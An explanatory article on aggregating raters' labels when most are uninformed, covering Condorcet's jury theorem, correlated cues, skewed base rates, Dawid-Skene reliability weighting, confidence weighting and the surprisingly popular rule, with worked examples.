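# Recovering correct labels when most raters are uninformed

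## When does the majority of raters give the wrong label?

Label aggregation is the task of combining several raters' judgments of the same item into a single label. Hospitals do it when several doctors read one scan, and AI developers do it when they hire people or run language models to judge whether an answer is correct or harmful. Often nobody can look up the correct label, so the organiser treats the majority label, the one that the largest number of raters chose, as correct. The Marquis de Condorcet worked out in 1785 why this tends to succeed, but it can fail systematically when only a minority of the raters know anything about the item. Economists and computer scientists have tried to recover the correct label in such cases by weighting raters according to their reliability, asking them to predict one another's answers, paying them for truthful reports, or letting them bet on what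 others will answer.

A rater's signal is their private evidence about an item, and it can come from information that others also have. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2002), in *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?*, point out that two experts can read the same file and form different impressions because one reads it better, and those impressions count as signals too. Raters are uninformed if their signals depend hardly or not at all on the correct label, and informed otherwise.

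The organiser has to get raters to report what they know (elicitation) and combine their reports into one label (aggregation). *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) treats elicitation as a problem of hidden information: the organiser cannot check any single report, and a rater who has to work for an honest answer may prefer to guess if guessing pays the same. Setting payment aside for now, suppose that every rater is honest and careful. The majority can still be wrong because of what the organiser asked or how the organiser counted the reports.

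### Condorcet's jury theorem

Take an item with two possible labels, one of them correct. Condorcet's theorem has two conditions:

- Independence: whether one rater is right carries no information about whether any other rater is right.
- Competence: every rater is right with the same probability *p*, and *p* is greater than one half.

If both conditions hold, the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

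The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sketches a short proof that the probability of a correct majority approaches 1. Under the two conditions, the votes behave like tosses of a single coin biased towards the correct answer. By the law of large numbers, the share of correct votes approaches *p* as the group grows. Since *p* is above one half, the correct votes in a large group almost certainly outnumber the wrong ones.

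Majority votes quickly become more accurate as raters are added. If each rater is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026), which restates the theorem for people who consult several AI models and cannot check the answers, gives 93.8% for fourteen raters with ties broken by a coin toss. A narrow majority is less reliable than that average. If the fourteen split 8 to 6, the majority is right with probability 84.5%, because only the two-vote margin counts as evidence and each vote of margin multiplies the odds that the majority is right by 0.7/0.3.

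Real raters differ in ability, and Condorcet's jury theorem still partly holds when they do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a very large group of independent voters still gets the right answer if its members are better than chance on average, even if many of them are not. But adding raters no longer always makes the majority more accurate. For example, if two raters who label by coin toss join one who always knows the answer, the majority is wrong a quarter of the time, because that is how often both tosses give the wrong label.

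### Random guessing

So it's tempting to think that a panel in which most raters know nothing must be unreliable. It need not be. Let 30% of raters always know the correct label and let the other 70% guess at random between two labels. The expected share of correct votes is

$$0.30 \times 1 + 0.70 \times 0.50 = 0.65.$$

The guessers' votes tend to cancel out, so the informed minority usually decides the label. With ten raters, three of them informed, the majority is right about 86% of the time (again breaking ties with a coin toss). With a hundred raters, thirty of them informed, it is right more than 99.9% of the time.

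The same holds with more than two labels, as long as the guesses spread evenly. If 10% of raters know the answer and 90% pick at random among four labels, the correct label gets 32.5% of the votes on average, which is less than a majority but more than the 22.5% that each wrong label gets.

Even if only a small minority of raters are informed and the rest guess at random, the majority will usually choose the correct label, given enough raters. The number needed can be large, because the correct label's average lead, as a share of the votes, equals the informed share, and random noise in that lead shrinks only with the square root of the number of raters. If 1% of raters are informed and there are two labels, the organiser needs about 27,000 raters for the majority to be right 95% of the time.

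### A shared cue

People who don't know an answer seldom guess at random. They look for a clue, and often they find the same one. Della Penna and Reid (2012), in *Crowd & Prejudice*, give the example of teaching assistants who grade exams in a subject that some of them don't understand and who might give higher marks for neat handwriting or long words. In another example, people translate a word from a language they don't speak by picking the word in their own language that sounds most like it. Della Penna and Reid call such a feature a prejudice. A more neutral name is a shared cue, meaning a feature that many raters follow although it gives little information about the correct label. Length could be a shared cue for people judging a chatbot's answers.

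Keep the 30% who always know, and let the other 70% follow a cue that misleads them, so that they are right only 20% of the time:

$$0.30 \times 1 + 0.70 \times 0.20 = 0.44.$$

The wrong label now gets 56% of the votes on average. Adding raters makes the majority less accurate, because the share of correct votes in a larger sample is more likely to be close to 44%. A majority of a hundred such raters is right about 4% of the time. For the correct label to get most of the votes on average, the informed share would have to exceed 37.5% with this cue, or one half with a cue that is always wrong.

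That calculation assumes that each uninformed rater reads the cue independently and has a 20% chance of choosing the right label. If the cue is a plain feature that they all see alike, they all give the same label. Every vote is then correct on the 20% of items where the cue indicates the right label, and 70% of votes are wrong on the rest. The average share of correct votes is still 44%, but the majority is right on only 20% of items, whatever the size of the panel.

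In this second version, the majority can give the wrong label even when the cue is fairly good. Suppose the cue is right on 60% of items. The average rater, counting both informed and uninformed, is then right 72% of the time, but the majority is right only 60% of the time. The raters seem accurate enough on average, but their labels are not independent, so adding a thousand more raters from the same pool would not help.

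Keeping raters apart does not make their votes independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that voters who don't influence each other can still cast correlated votes, because they share evidence, concepts, training and distracting circumstances. In its more realistic version of the theorem, which allows for these common causes, the majority's accuracy in a very large group rises only to the probability that the common circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they favour neither side. In the example, that limit is the cue's 60%.

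For a general measure of the damage, let $\rho$ be the average correlation between two raters' correctness: 0 if they are right and wrong independently, 1 if they are always right or wrong together. With *N* raters, each right with probability *p*, the variance of the share of correct votes is, as *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) sets out,

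$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\bigl(1+(N-1)\rho\bigr).$$

If $\rho$ is zero, this variance goes to zero as *N* grows, and the law of large numbers applies. If $\rho$ stays above zero, the variance never falls below $p(1-p)\rho$. The number of effective votes, $N/(1+(N-1)\rho)$, is the size of an independent panel with the same variance. At a correlation of 0.44, nine raters are equivalent to two independent ones, and adding more raters would never bring the total above 2.3. Language models used as judges seem to be about this correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine was equivalent to between 2.0 and 2.4 independent votes, and the best single judge did better than the panel.

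The votes on a single item don't show whether the majority is wrong. If ten independent raters, each right 70% of the time, all agree, they are right with probability 99.98%. If the ten agree because they all followed one cue, they are only as reliable as that cue. Sasahara and colleagues note that a user who sees only the verdicts cannot tell whether a unanimous panel is right or wrong.

### A lopsided prior

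A majority can also be wrong when every rater has useful evidence, reads it correctly and reasons without error. This happens when one label is much more common than the other.

Suppose that 5% of a language model's outputs are harmful. Raters look for a warning sign, which a rater will notice in 80% of harmful outputs and in 20% of harmless ones, independently of what other raters notice. The sign is decent evidence: it is four times as likely to turn up if the output is harmful. A rater who sees it applies Bayes' rule, which weighs each possibility by how common it is and by how well it fits the evidence:

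$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.80}{0.05 \times 0.80 + 0.95 \times 0.20} = \frac{0.04}{0.23} \approx 0.17.$$

Seeing the sign raises a rater's probability of harm from 5% to 17%, so "harmless" is still the better guess by a wide margin. A rater who doesn't see the sign puts the probability at about 1%. Every rater therefore votes "harmless" on every item. The votes are correct 95% of the time but wrong on every harmful output, and those are presumably the outputs the organiser wanted to find.

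The raters had useful information that was lost in the vote. If they had reported whether they saw the sign, about 80% would have said yes for a harmful output and about 20% for a harmless one, so a reasonable number of reports would have clearly distinguished the two. Even three raters can be enough. If all three see the sign, each would still vote "harmless" when asked separately for a best guess, but their combined reports raise the odds of harm from 1:19 to 64:19, or a probability of 77%.

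Voting theorists have names for the two ways of answering. Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of Strategic Voting*, call a vote informative if it honestly reflects the voter's signal, and sincere if the voter picks the option they would choose if deciding alone. The two coincide when the prior is balanced and the signals are equally good in both directions. Austen-Smith and Banks (1996), in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, observed that most proofs of the jury theorem had assumed sincere voting without saying so, and showed that people who all want the best decision may have reason not to vote sincerely. A person's vote changes the outcome only if the others are evenly split, and an even split is evidence about the answer. That motive matters less in labelling, because a paid rater typically has no stake in which label wins. The difference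 between reporting a signal and reporting a best guess still matters just as much.

The wording of the question determines which kind of answer the organiser gets. "Is this output more likely harmful or harmless?" asks for a best guess, and in the example every rater would answer "harmless". "Flag this output if the chance of harm is above 10%" would separate the raters who saw the sign, who put the chance at 17%, from the others, who put it at 1%. Choosing that cut-off takes some knowledge of the base rate.

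There is evidence of the same effect in real judgments of art prices. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) had art professionals, mostly gallery managers, estimate the market price of 90 twentieth-century artworks. Their statistical fit implies that, for a work worth 100,000 dollars, the average professional had a 30% chance of placing it above 30,000 dollars, while a majority vote had a 10% chance of doing so. Prelec and colleagues attribute this to the shared knowledge that expensive works are rare. Each person reasonably relies on that base rate, but the vote counts it once per person even though it is a single piece of evidence.

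### Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?

Asking for signals instead of best guesses solved the harm example because 80% and 20% lie on either side of one half, but this isn't guaranteed in other cases. In an example that Han and colleagues use, voters judge whether a virus is dangerous after a week of rising case numbers. Each voter has an 80% chance of receiving an alarming signal if the risk is high and a 60% chance if it is low. Most signals are alarming either way, so the majority of honest signal reports gives the wrong answer whenever the risk is low. A threshold of 70% would separate the two cases, but the organiser would have to know to use it.

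In their best-known example, Prelec and colleagues gave people statements that named the largest city in a US state as its capital. Most respondents agreed that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but the capital is Harrisburg. The majority was probably wrong because most people know little more about Philadelphia than that it is a large, historic city, while a minority also has evidence that points to Harrisburg.

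Their model of the question assumes a common prior, meaning that all raters begin with the same beliefs about how likely each label is and how people would answer if it were correct. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich suggest treating the prior probability of a label as the one that someone unfamiliar with the particular case would assign, such as the average success rate of an operation before anyone has examined the patient. For Philadelphia, the prior reflects what everybody knows, that the city is big and famous, and favours yes by 7 to 5. A common prior is a strong assumption, and Lehmann notes that respondents in published data sets often hold very different priors.

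Each rater then receives a private signal, which in this model is simply a yes or a no, and votes accordingly. The shares depend on the truth:

| | Prior probability | Share voting yes | Share voting no |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Philadelphia is the capital | 7/12 | 20/21 | 1/21 |
| Philadelphia is not the capital | 5/12 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The raters know all the numbers in this table. They don't know which row they are in. Someone whose signal is yes works out the probability that yes is correct:

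$$\frac{\frac{7}{12}\times\frac{20}{21}}{\frac{7}{12}\times\frac{20}{21}+\frac{5}{12}\times\frac{2}{3}} = \frac{10/18}{15/18} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

Someone whose signal is no does the same for no:

$$\frac{\frac{5}{12}\times\frac{1}{3}}{\frac{5}{12}\times\frac{1}{3}+\frac{7}{12}\times\frac{1}{21}} = \frac{5/36}{6/36} = \frac{5}{6}.$$

Each rater votes for the label they find more likely, with a confidence of 2/3 for yes voters and 5/6 for no voters. Each rater's signal matches their best guess, so asking for either one produces the same votes. Philadelphia is not the capital, but two thirds of the raters vote yes, so the majority is wrong. Adding more raters would only bring the share of yes votes closer to two thirds.

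Condorcet's theorem assumes that raters are competent, meaning more often right than wrong, and that their errors are independent. Averaged over both rows of the table, a rater is right 25 times in 36, or 69% of the time, so the raters are competent. But their errors are not independent, since nearly all of them fall in the second row. Within each row the votes are independent, but in the second row each rater is right only one time in three, so competence fails there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a general problem. The more of the raters' common circumstances one holds fixed to make independence plausible, the more likely it is that some of those circumstances make most people wrong.

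Wrong majorities are not rare in the model. When Prelec and colleagues simulated ideal Bayesian raters with randomly drawn priors and vote shares, individuals were right 75% of the time and majorities 86%. Majorities of 90% were right about nine times in ten, but majorities of 55% were right barely more than half the time. The exact figures depend on how the priors and vote shares are drawn.

An organiser who had the table could work out the answer from the vote count. If Philadelphia were the capital, about 95% of raters would vote yes, but only 67% do, so it is not the capital. The organiser does not have the table, but the raters in the model know its contents, at least implicitly. Under the surprisingly popular rule, the organiser draws on that knowledge by asking raters to predict how the others will vote.

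## Can weighting raters by reliability or confidence find the right label?

The simplest repair to a majority vote is to keep the votes but stop counting them equally. If the organiser knows how often each rater is right, there is an exact answer to how much each vote should count. Nitzan and Paroush gave it in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), for two equally common labels and raters who err independently. The rule with the fewest errors gives a rater of accuracy *p* the weight

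$$w=\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

adds up the weights behind each label, and picks the label with the larger total. This is Bayes' rule in logarithms. As with equally accurate raters, each independent vote multiplies the odds on its label by *p*/(1−*p*), and the logarithm turns the product into a sum.

Suppose three raters who are right 90% of the time choose one label, and seven who are right 55% of the time choose the other. The three have weights of about 2.2 each, for a total of 6.6, and the seven have weights of about 0.2 each, for a total of 1.4. The label chosen by the three wins, and the odds that it is correct are about 179 to 1. The seven never change the result, because even when the three split two to one, their net weight of 2.2 exceeds the seven's combined 1.4. The weighted panel is right 97% of the time, while a simple majority of the ten is right 85% of the time.

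A rater who guesses at random has *p* = 0.5 and a weight of zero. Below 0.5 the weight is negative because, as *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) points out, the organiser can reverse the votes of someone who is consistently wrong. If one label is more common than the other, the organiser adds the logarithm of the prior odds to the more common label's total. In *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, Berend and Kontorovich (2013) regard independence as the only truly restrictive assumption, since the organiser can easily estimate how common each label is.

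They also prove that the weighted vote errs with probability at most $e^{-\Phi/2}$, where $\Phi$ is the sum of $(p-\tfrac12)\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ over all raters. A rater who is right 90% of the time adds 0.88 to this sum and one who is right 55% of the time adds 0.01, so by this measure one 90% rater is worth about 88 raters at 55%. Adding uninformed raters leaves the sum, and therefore the bound, unchanged.

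All of this assumes that the organiser knows the raters' accuracies. The organiser can estimate them with gold questions, items whose correct label is already known. Short tests are risky because someone who gets three out of three right has an estimated accuracy of 100% and therefore an infinite weight. For small samples, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a safer weight, the estimated accuracy minus one half, which stays finite but cannot make full use of a single outstanding expert.

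### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate raters' accuracies without any correct labels. They were addressing errors in patient records. In their data, five anaesthetists used a four-point scale to rate the health of 45 patients before surgery. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) reanalyse these data in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*.

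It may seem odd that votes alone can reveal who is accurate, but three raters and two labels are enough to see why. Write $a=2p-1$ for each rater, so that *a* is 1 for someone who is always right and 0 for a guesser. If two raters err independently, they agree on a share $(1+a_1a_2)/2$ of items. The organiser can observe that share, and so learns the product $a_1a_2$. Three raters give three such products, and

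$$a_1^2=\frac{(a_1a_2)(a_1a_3)}{a_2a_3}.$$

Suppose Ann and Ben agree on 74% of items, Ann and Cal on 58%, and Ben and Cal on 56%. The products of their *a* values are then 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Ann's $a^2$ is $0.48 \times 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64$, so her *a* is 0.8 and she is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for Ben and 60% for Cal.

With more raters, and with gaps in who rated what, the Dawid-Skene method reaches its estimates by going back and forth:

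1. Give every item provisional probabilities for its labels, typically the share of votes each label received.
2. Treat those probabilities as correct and work out how often each rater matches them.
3. Use these accuracies to recompute the label probabilities for every item by Bayes' rule.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

With two labels and one accuracy per rater, step 3 is just the log-odds vote. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (2018) calls this the one-coin model. The full method gives each rater an error matrix, which records how often the rater chooses each label when a given label is correct. If $\pi_k$ is how common label *k* is, and $\theta_{j,k,y}$ is the probability that rater *j* answers *y* when *k* is correct, then

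$$P(k\mid\text{votes})=\frac{\pi_k\prod_j\theta_{j,k,y_j}}{\sum_m\pi_m\prod_j\theta_{j,m,y_j}}.$$

The matrix lets the organiser correct for a rater who calls almost everything harmful, by giving that rater's "harmful" votes little weight and "harmless" votes a lot. It doesn't help in the earlier example of rare harmful outputs, where every rater sensibly votes "harmless" on every item. Because the votes are the same for every item, no weighting can separate the harmful items from the harmless ones.

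Dawid and Skene called the procedure "slow but sure". Each round fits the votes at least as well as the last, but the procedure can stop at a solution that is better than similar ones without being the best overall. This is hard to avoid. Shah and Zhou (2014) proved in *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* that if a model allows for raters who answer at random, the function to be minimised cannot be convex, the bowl shape that would rule out such solutions. The estimates can also be too extreme. Pullin and colleagues note that the standard procedure often returns probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, and they prevent this by starting from a weak assumption that raters are right about 60% of the time.

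### Swapping the labels

That assumption also determines the sign of each rater's *a*, which the votes alone can't. In the example, Ann's $a^2$ was 0.64, so her *a* could equally be −0.8. She would then be right 10% of the time, Ben 20% and Cal 40%. Ann and Ben would still agree on 74% of items, because 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.74. In general, if the organiser swaps the two labels on every item and replaces each accuracy *p* with 1−*p*, the result fits the votes equally well. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) describes two peaks in the likelihood, one with cooperative raters and one with adversarial raters who know the answer and give the wrong one.

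More votes cannot break the tie, so the organiser has to break it with an assumption. Shah and Zhou list the usual ones: that every rater is right at least half the time, that the average rater is, or that one particular rater is. The theoretical guarantees also depend on such assumptions. *Snorkel* (2017), which presents software for labelling training data with many rough rules instead of people, cites an upper limit on the error rate that shrinks exponentially with the number of labellers, provided their mean accuracy is above one half.

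This is a serious problem when only a minority is informed. Take the earlier panel of 30% informed raters and 70% who independently misread a cue, with a mean accuracy of 44%. Under the swapped solution, the informed raters appear to be always wrong and the cue-followers right 80% of the time, for a mean of 56%. An organiser who assumes that raters beat chance on average will choose the swapped solution, give the informed raters negative weights, and get almost every label wrong. This is worse than a plain majority of a hundred such raters, which was right 4% of the time.

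But in this case, if the organiser can name one informed rater and assume only that this person beats chance, the same calculation gets almost every label right.

### When the cue-followers look reliable

Estimating raters' accuracy from their agreement works only if they agree because their answers both depend on the correct label. This requires their answers to be independent of each other once the correct label is fixed, which *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls the key assumption of the Dawid-Skene model.

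Suppose again that 70 of a hundred raters follow the plain cue, which is right on 60% of items, and the other 30 know the answer. The votes could mean that the 30 are always right and the 70 each err on 40% of items, or that the 70 are always right and the 30 each err on 40%. The model assumes that raters err independently, which makes 30 raters far more likely than 70 to all make the same errors. So the method rates the cue-followers as nearly perfect and the informed raters as mediocre. Its labels are right on 60% of items, the same as the majority's, but it gives each label a probability close to 100%.

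Cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology that Romney, Weller and Batchelder introduced in 1986, is closely related to this model. A researcher who doesn't know the answers questions members of a culture, and infers from their agreement both the culture's answers and how well each person knows them. The blog post *Large language model alignment “bias” and cultural consensus theory* explains that the theory goes beyond Dawid and Skene by allowing for more than one consensus. With the hundred raters, it could separate the 70 from the 30, but the organiser still would not know which group to believe. An anthropologist may not need to know, because they are studying what each group believes, but someone checking medical scans needs the correct label.

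Real votes violate the independence assumption even when nobody has planted a cue, because some items are hard for everyone. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter fitted several models to ratings of thousands of dental X-rays, each rated by the same five dentists, and of thousands of sentence pairs rated by paid online workers. They then used each model to generate artificial votes and compared these with the real ones. The Dawid-Skene model failed this test, and only models that included both item difficulty and separate accuracies for positive and negative items passed. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) also found errors caused by the item rather than the rater in labels for a language task. One sentence they use to illustrate ambiguity is "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", where even careful raters may be unsure whether the bird or the cage can talk.

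A difficulty term makes the model's uncertainty estimates more accurate. It probably helps less with an item that most competent raters get wrong, since the votes may look the same as those on an easier item with the opposite label.

### 376 people, 1,200 claims

The best evidence on how much these methods help with real people comes from *Collective inference of the truth of propositions from crowd probability judgments* (Stinson, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote 1,200 general-knowledge claims, half true and half false, on subjects from geography to sport. One was that the first handheld digital calculator dates from the 1960s. US citizens recruited online had 20 seconds per claim to rate its probability of being true by clicking on a scale from 0% to 100%. The researchers excluded anyone who failed on trivially easy claims such as "All fish can fly". Of 504 paid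 participants, 376 completed all six sessions and judged every claim.

The table shows the share of claims that each method put on the right side of 50%. The methods below majority vote used 50 to 100 ratings per claim.

| Method | Accuracy | Correct answers supplied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One rater picked at random | 62% | none |
| Majority vote | about 70% | none |
| Average of the probabilities | 75% | none |
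| Average of the log-odds | 77% | none |
| Average of the log-odds, corrected for each rater's habits | 82% | 600 claims |
| Raters' habits and answers inferred together | 83% | none |

Probability ratings help because a vote counts a 51% rating the same as a 99% rating. Averaging log-odds instead of probabilities gives even more influence to people whose ratings are near 0% or 100%. The larger gain came from correcting each person's ratings separately, because this removes the influence of people whose ratings have little to do with the truth. Participants were overconfident on average, but correcting everyone by the same amount did not improve accuracy.

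The last method in the table extends Dawid-Skene. Instead of a single accuracy for each person, it uses a profile of how often that person clicks in each fifth of the scale when a claim is true and when it is false. It alternates between estimating these profiles and estimating the answers. It did as well as the method that had 600 correct answers to learn from, and it beat the original Dawid-Skene model, which uses only yes-or-no votes.

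However, the conditions favoured the method. The average participant beat chance, so the label-swap tie was resolved correctly, and everyone rated far more items than would be feasible in most labelling projects. With only one rating per person, the method could not have estimated each rater's profile.

The results also show that real raters' errors are far from independent. If people who are right 62% of the time erred independently, a majority of a hundred would be right on 99% of claims, but it was right on only about 70%. Stinson and colleagues also found that the final probabilities were far too confident when they added up the raters' log-odds, which is correct for independent evidence, and underconfident when they averaged them, which suits raters who all share the same evidence. People's evidence overlaps to some unknown degree. The joint method was overconfident too, and a further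 100 claims with known answers were enough to correct this. The correction makes the probabilities trustworthy but does not fix wrong labels.

Weighting raters by past reliability also depends on the same people being informed from one item to the next. Stinson and colleagues note that a person may be reliable on some topics and not on others, and that a manipulator could build up a good record and then exploit it on the few claims that matter. If there is only one question, raters have no record on which to base the weights.

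### Votes with confidence

Raters can report their confidence even when there is only one question. The few people who know that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania may be more confident than the many who assume it is Philadelphia. If so, the organiser could weight each vote by the rater's confidence.

Weighting votes by confidence helps somewhat. Prelec and colleagues collected confidence ratings on 290 items, and their reported error rates imply that confidence-weighted voting made about 15% fewer errors than majority voting. It did not help on the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. People who wrongly voted yes were about as confident as people who voted no, so the larger group still won.

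Prelec and colleagues proved that weighting raters by confidence can fail even if every rater is a perfect Bayesian and the panel is infinitely large, so the failure doesn't require raters to misjudge their own knowledge. They compared the Philadelphia question with one whose correct answer is yes: is Columbia the capital of South Carolina? In their model of the Columbia question, raters have a prior of 1/3 for yes.

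| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prior probability of yes | 7/12 | 1/3 |
| Share voting yes if yes is correct | 20/21 | 2/3 |
| Share voting yes if no is correct | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Correct answer | no | yes |
| Actual share voting yes | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Confidence of yes voters | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Confidence of no voters | 5/6 | 5/6 |

The Columbia confidences follow from Bayes' rule, as the Philadelphia ones did. For a yes voter,

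$$\frac{\frac13\times\frac23}{\frac13\times\frac23+\frac23\times\frac16}=\frac{2/9}{3/9}=\frac23,$$

and the same calculation gives a no voter 5/6.

An organiser who collects votes and confidences sees only the last three rows, which are identical for the two questions. Any rule that uses only this information must give the same answer to both questions, so it gets one of them wrong. Weighting each vote by its confidence gives yes a total of 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.44 and no a total of 1/3 × 5/6 = 0.28, so this rule picks yes for both questions and gets Philadelphia wrong. Weighting by the log-odds of the confidence gives 0.46 to yes and 0.54 to no, so that rule picks no for both and gets Columbia wrong.

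A rater's confidence combines what everyone already believed with what the rater privately learned. A yes voter on Philadelphia moved from 58% to 67%, while a yes voter on Columbia moved from 33% to 67% on much stronger evidence. The organiser sees only the 67% in both cases, so can't tell which voter had the stronger evidence.

The same ambiguity arises with any set of votes and confidences. Prelec and colleagues show that, whichever answer is chosen, some prior and some pattern of evidence would make that answer correct and lead ideal raters to report exactly those numbers. Their construction divides the share of raters who received each signal by the probability those raters give to the chosen answer. Rescaled to add up to one, the results are the probabilities that raters must have assigned to each signal before anyone knew the answer, and the confidences then determine the rest of the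 model. Applied to the shared rows of the table, the construction produces the Columbia model if the chosen answer is yes and the Philadelphia model if it is no.

The construction fails if some rater gives the chosen answer a probability of zero, because it would require dividing by zero. An ideal rater who is certain is always right, so one such rater would settle the question, but real people are often certain and wrong. An organiser who knew the prior could also tell the two questions apart, since 7/12 fits only the first column and 1/3 only the second. However, the organiser cannot work out from votes and confidences what the raters believed before they saw their own evidence.

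## How can raters' predictions about other raters reveal the right label?

To apply the surprisingly popular rule, the organiser asks each rater which label is correct and has them predict what percentage of the other raters will choose each label. The organiser averages these predictions and picks the surprisingly popular answer, the one whose actual share of votes exceeds its average predicted share. With two labels, at most one can qualify, because if one gets more votes than predicted, the other gets fewer. Prelec and colleagues proposed the rule for single questions, where the organiser has no past record of the raters and no gold questions.

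### The proof for two labels

Let *p* be the share of raters who vote for the correct label, and let *q* be the share who would have voted for that same label if it had been wrong. Ideal raters know both numbers but don't know which label is correct. So a rater who gives the correct label a probability of *t* predicts that its share of the votes will be

$$t\,p+(1-t)\,q.$$

If *p* is greater than *q*, this prediction is below *p* for every rater who is not certain. The average prediction is then also below *p*, the share the correct label actually gets, so the correct label is surprisingly popular.

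It remains to show that *p* is greater than *q*, in other words that a label gets more votes when it is correct than when it is wrong. Let $\pi$ be the prior probability of the correct label, and let *r* be its probability given only that one randomly chosen rater voted for it. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{p}{q}=\frac{r/(1-r)}{\pi/(1-\pi)},$$

so *p* exceeds *q* whenever *r* exceeds $\pi$. Raters who vote for the label give it a probability above some cut-off, such as one half, and raters who vote against it give it a probability below that cut-off. Averaged over everything a rater might see, these probabilities must equal the prior. The average among those who vote for the label is therefore above the prior, and that average is *r*.

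For Philadelphia, 20/21 of raters would vote yes if it were the capital, and 2/3 vote yes because it is not. Yes voters give yes a probability of 2/3, so they predict a yes share of

$$\frac23\times\frac{20}{21}+\frac13\times\frac23=\frac67.$$

No voters give yes a probability of only 1/6 and predict

$$\frac16\times\frac{20}{21}+\frac56\times\frac23=\frac57.$$

Two thirds of the raters vote yes, so the average predicted share of yes votes is 17/21, or 81%. The actual share is 67%, which is lower than predicted, so the rule correctly picks no.

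For Columbia, yes voters predict a yes share of 1/2 and no voters predict 1/4. The average prediction is 42%, below the actual share of again 67%, so the rule correctly picks yes. The predictions distinguish the two questions, which no method could do from votes and confidences alone.

Real answers can follow the same pattern. *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games* (Lee, Danileiko and Vi, 2018) illustrates the rule with Prelec and colleagues' data on whether Seattle is the capital of Washington. 68% of respondents said yes, but on average they predicted that 89% would, so the rule gives the correct answer, no. Many of those who said no expected fewer than 10% of the others to agree with them.

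### A threshold other than 50%

With two labels, the rule is equivalent to a vote with an adjusted threshold. Suppose yes voters predict on average that a share *y* will vote yes, and no voters predict a share *n*. If the actual share is *v*, yes wins when *v* is greater than $vy+(1-v)n$, which means when

$$v>\frac{n}{n+1-y}.$$

This threshold is 5/6 for Philadelphia and 1/3 for Columbia. In the model, it is the share of yes votes that someone who knew only the prior would expect. For Philadelphia, that is 7/12 × 20/21 + 5/12 × 2/3 = 5/6. Neither the organiser nor any single rater has to calculate it, because the two groups' predictions together determine it.

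In the earlier virus example, ideal voters' predictions would supply the threshold between 60% and 80% that the organiser lacked.

The proof also works if raters use a cut-off other than one half, which helps when harmful outputs are rare. Suppose raters flag any output that they think has more than a 10% chance of being harmful. On average, they predict that 29% of raters will flag a harmful output, but 80% do. For a harmless output, they predict 23%, but only 20% flag it, so the rule labels both correctly. The rule does need some disagreement among raters. If the organiser asks for a best guess instead, everyone votes "harmless" and predicts that everyone else will too, so no answer is surprisingly popular.

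### What raters must know about each other

The proof assumes a common prior and a very large panel. In practice, the rule can still work when raters reason less well, as long as the average prediction falls between the share of votes the label would get if correct and the share it would get if wrong. Prelec and colleagues give the example of raters who ignore the possibility that they are wrong and predict the vote share in the situation they think more likely. On the Philadelphia question, "yes" voters would then predict 95% and "no" voters 67%. The average would be 86%, and "no" would still win.

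If the average prediction falls outside that range, the rule can go wrong. If raters had predicted that only 60% would vote yes on Philadelphia, yes would have been surprisingly popular at 67%. Ideal raters would never predict 60%, because they know that at least two thirds vote yes whichever answer is correct. Real raters might, if they underestimate how many people share a misconception.

In the earlier panel, 30 raters are informed and 70 follow a plain cue that is right on 60% of items. On an item where the cue misleads, 70% vote for the wrong label. Cue-followers who know these figures predict 88% for that label, since they expect everyone to choose it if the cue is right and 70% otherwise. The informed raters know that the cue is misleading and predict 70%. The average prediction is 83%, so the wrong label gets fewer votes than predicted and the correct one wins, whereas the Dawid-Skene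 method would pick the wrong one.

However, this works only if the informed raters have some idea that most of the others are being misled. Suppose they assume that most raters know the answer too, and predict that just 10% will choose the wrong label. The average prediction then drops to 65%, and the wrong label, with 70% of the votes, is surprisingly popular. To avoid this, the informed raters have to predict at least 28% for the wrong label.

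The opposite problem arises when a minority is wrong and the majority underestimates its size. A reader's comment on Overcoming Bias' *Surprising Popularity*, a blog post about the rule, gives the example of whether homeopathy cures cancer. If 10% of raters believe it does and correctly predict that 10% will say so, while the other 90% predict 3%, the average prediction is 3.7%. The actual share is higher, so the rule selects "yes". An informed minority of the same size could produce the same votes and predictions, so the organiser could not tell from these reports whether the minority was informed or wrong.

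Raters who find the prediction too hard do less harm. Prelec and colleagues expect them to answer 50:50 or at random, which moves the result towards a majority vote. If everyone predicts 50:50, the rule gives the same answer as a majority vote. On the Philadelphia question, the rule still gets the right answer as long as fewer than 46% of raters predict 50:50, assuming they are spread evenly across yes and no voters.

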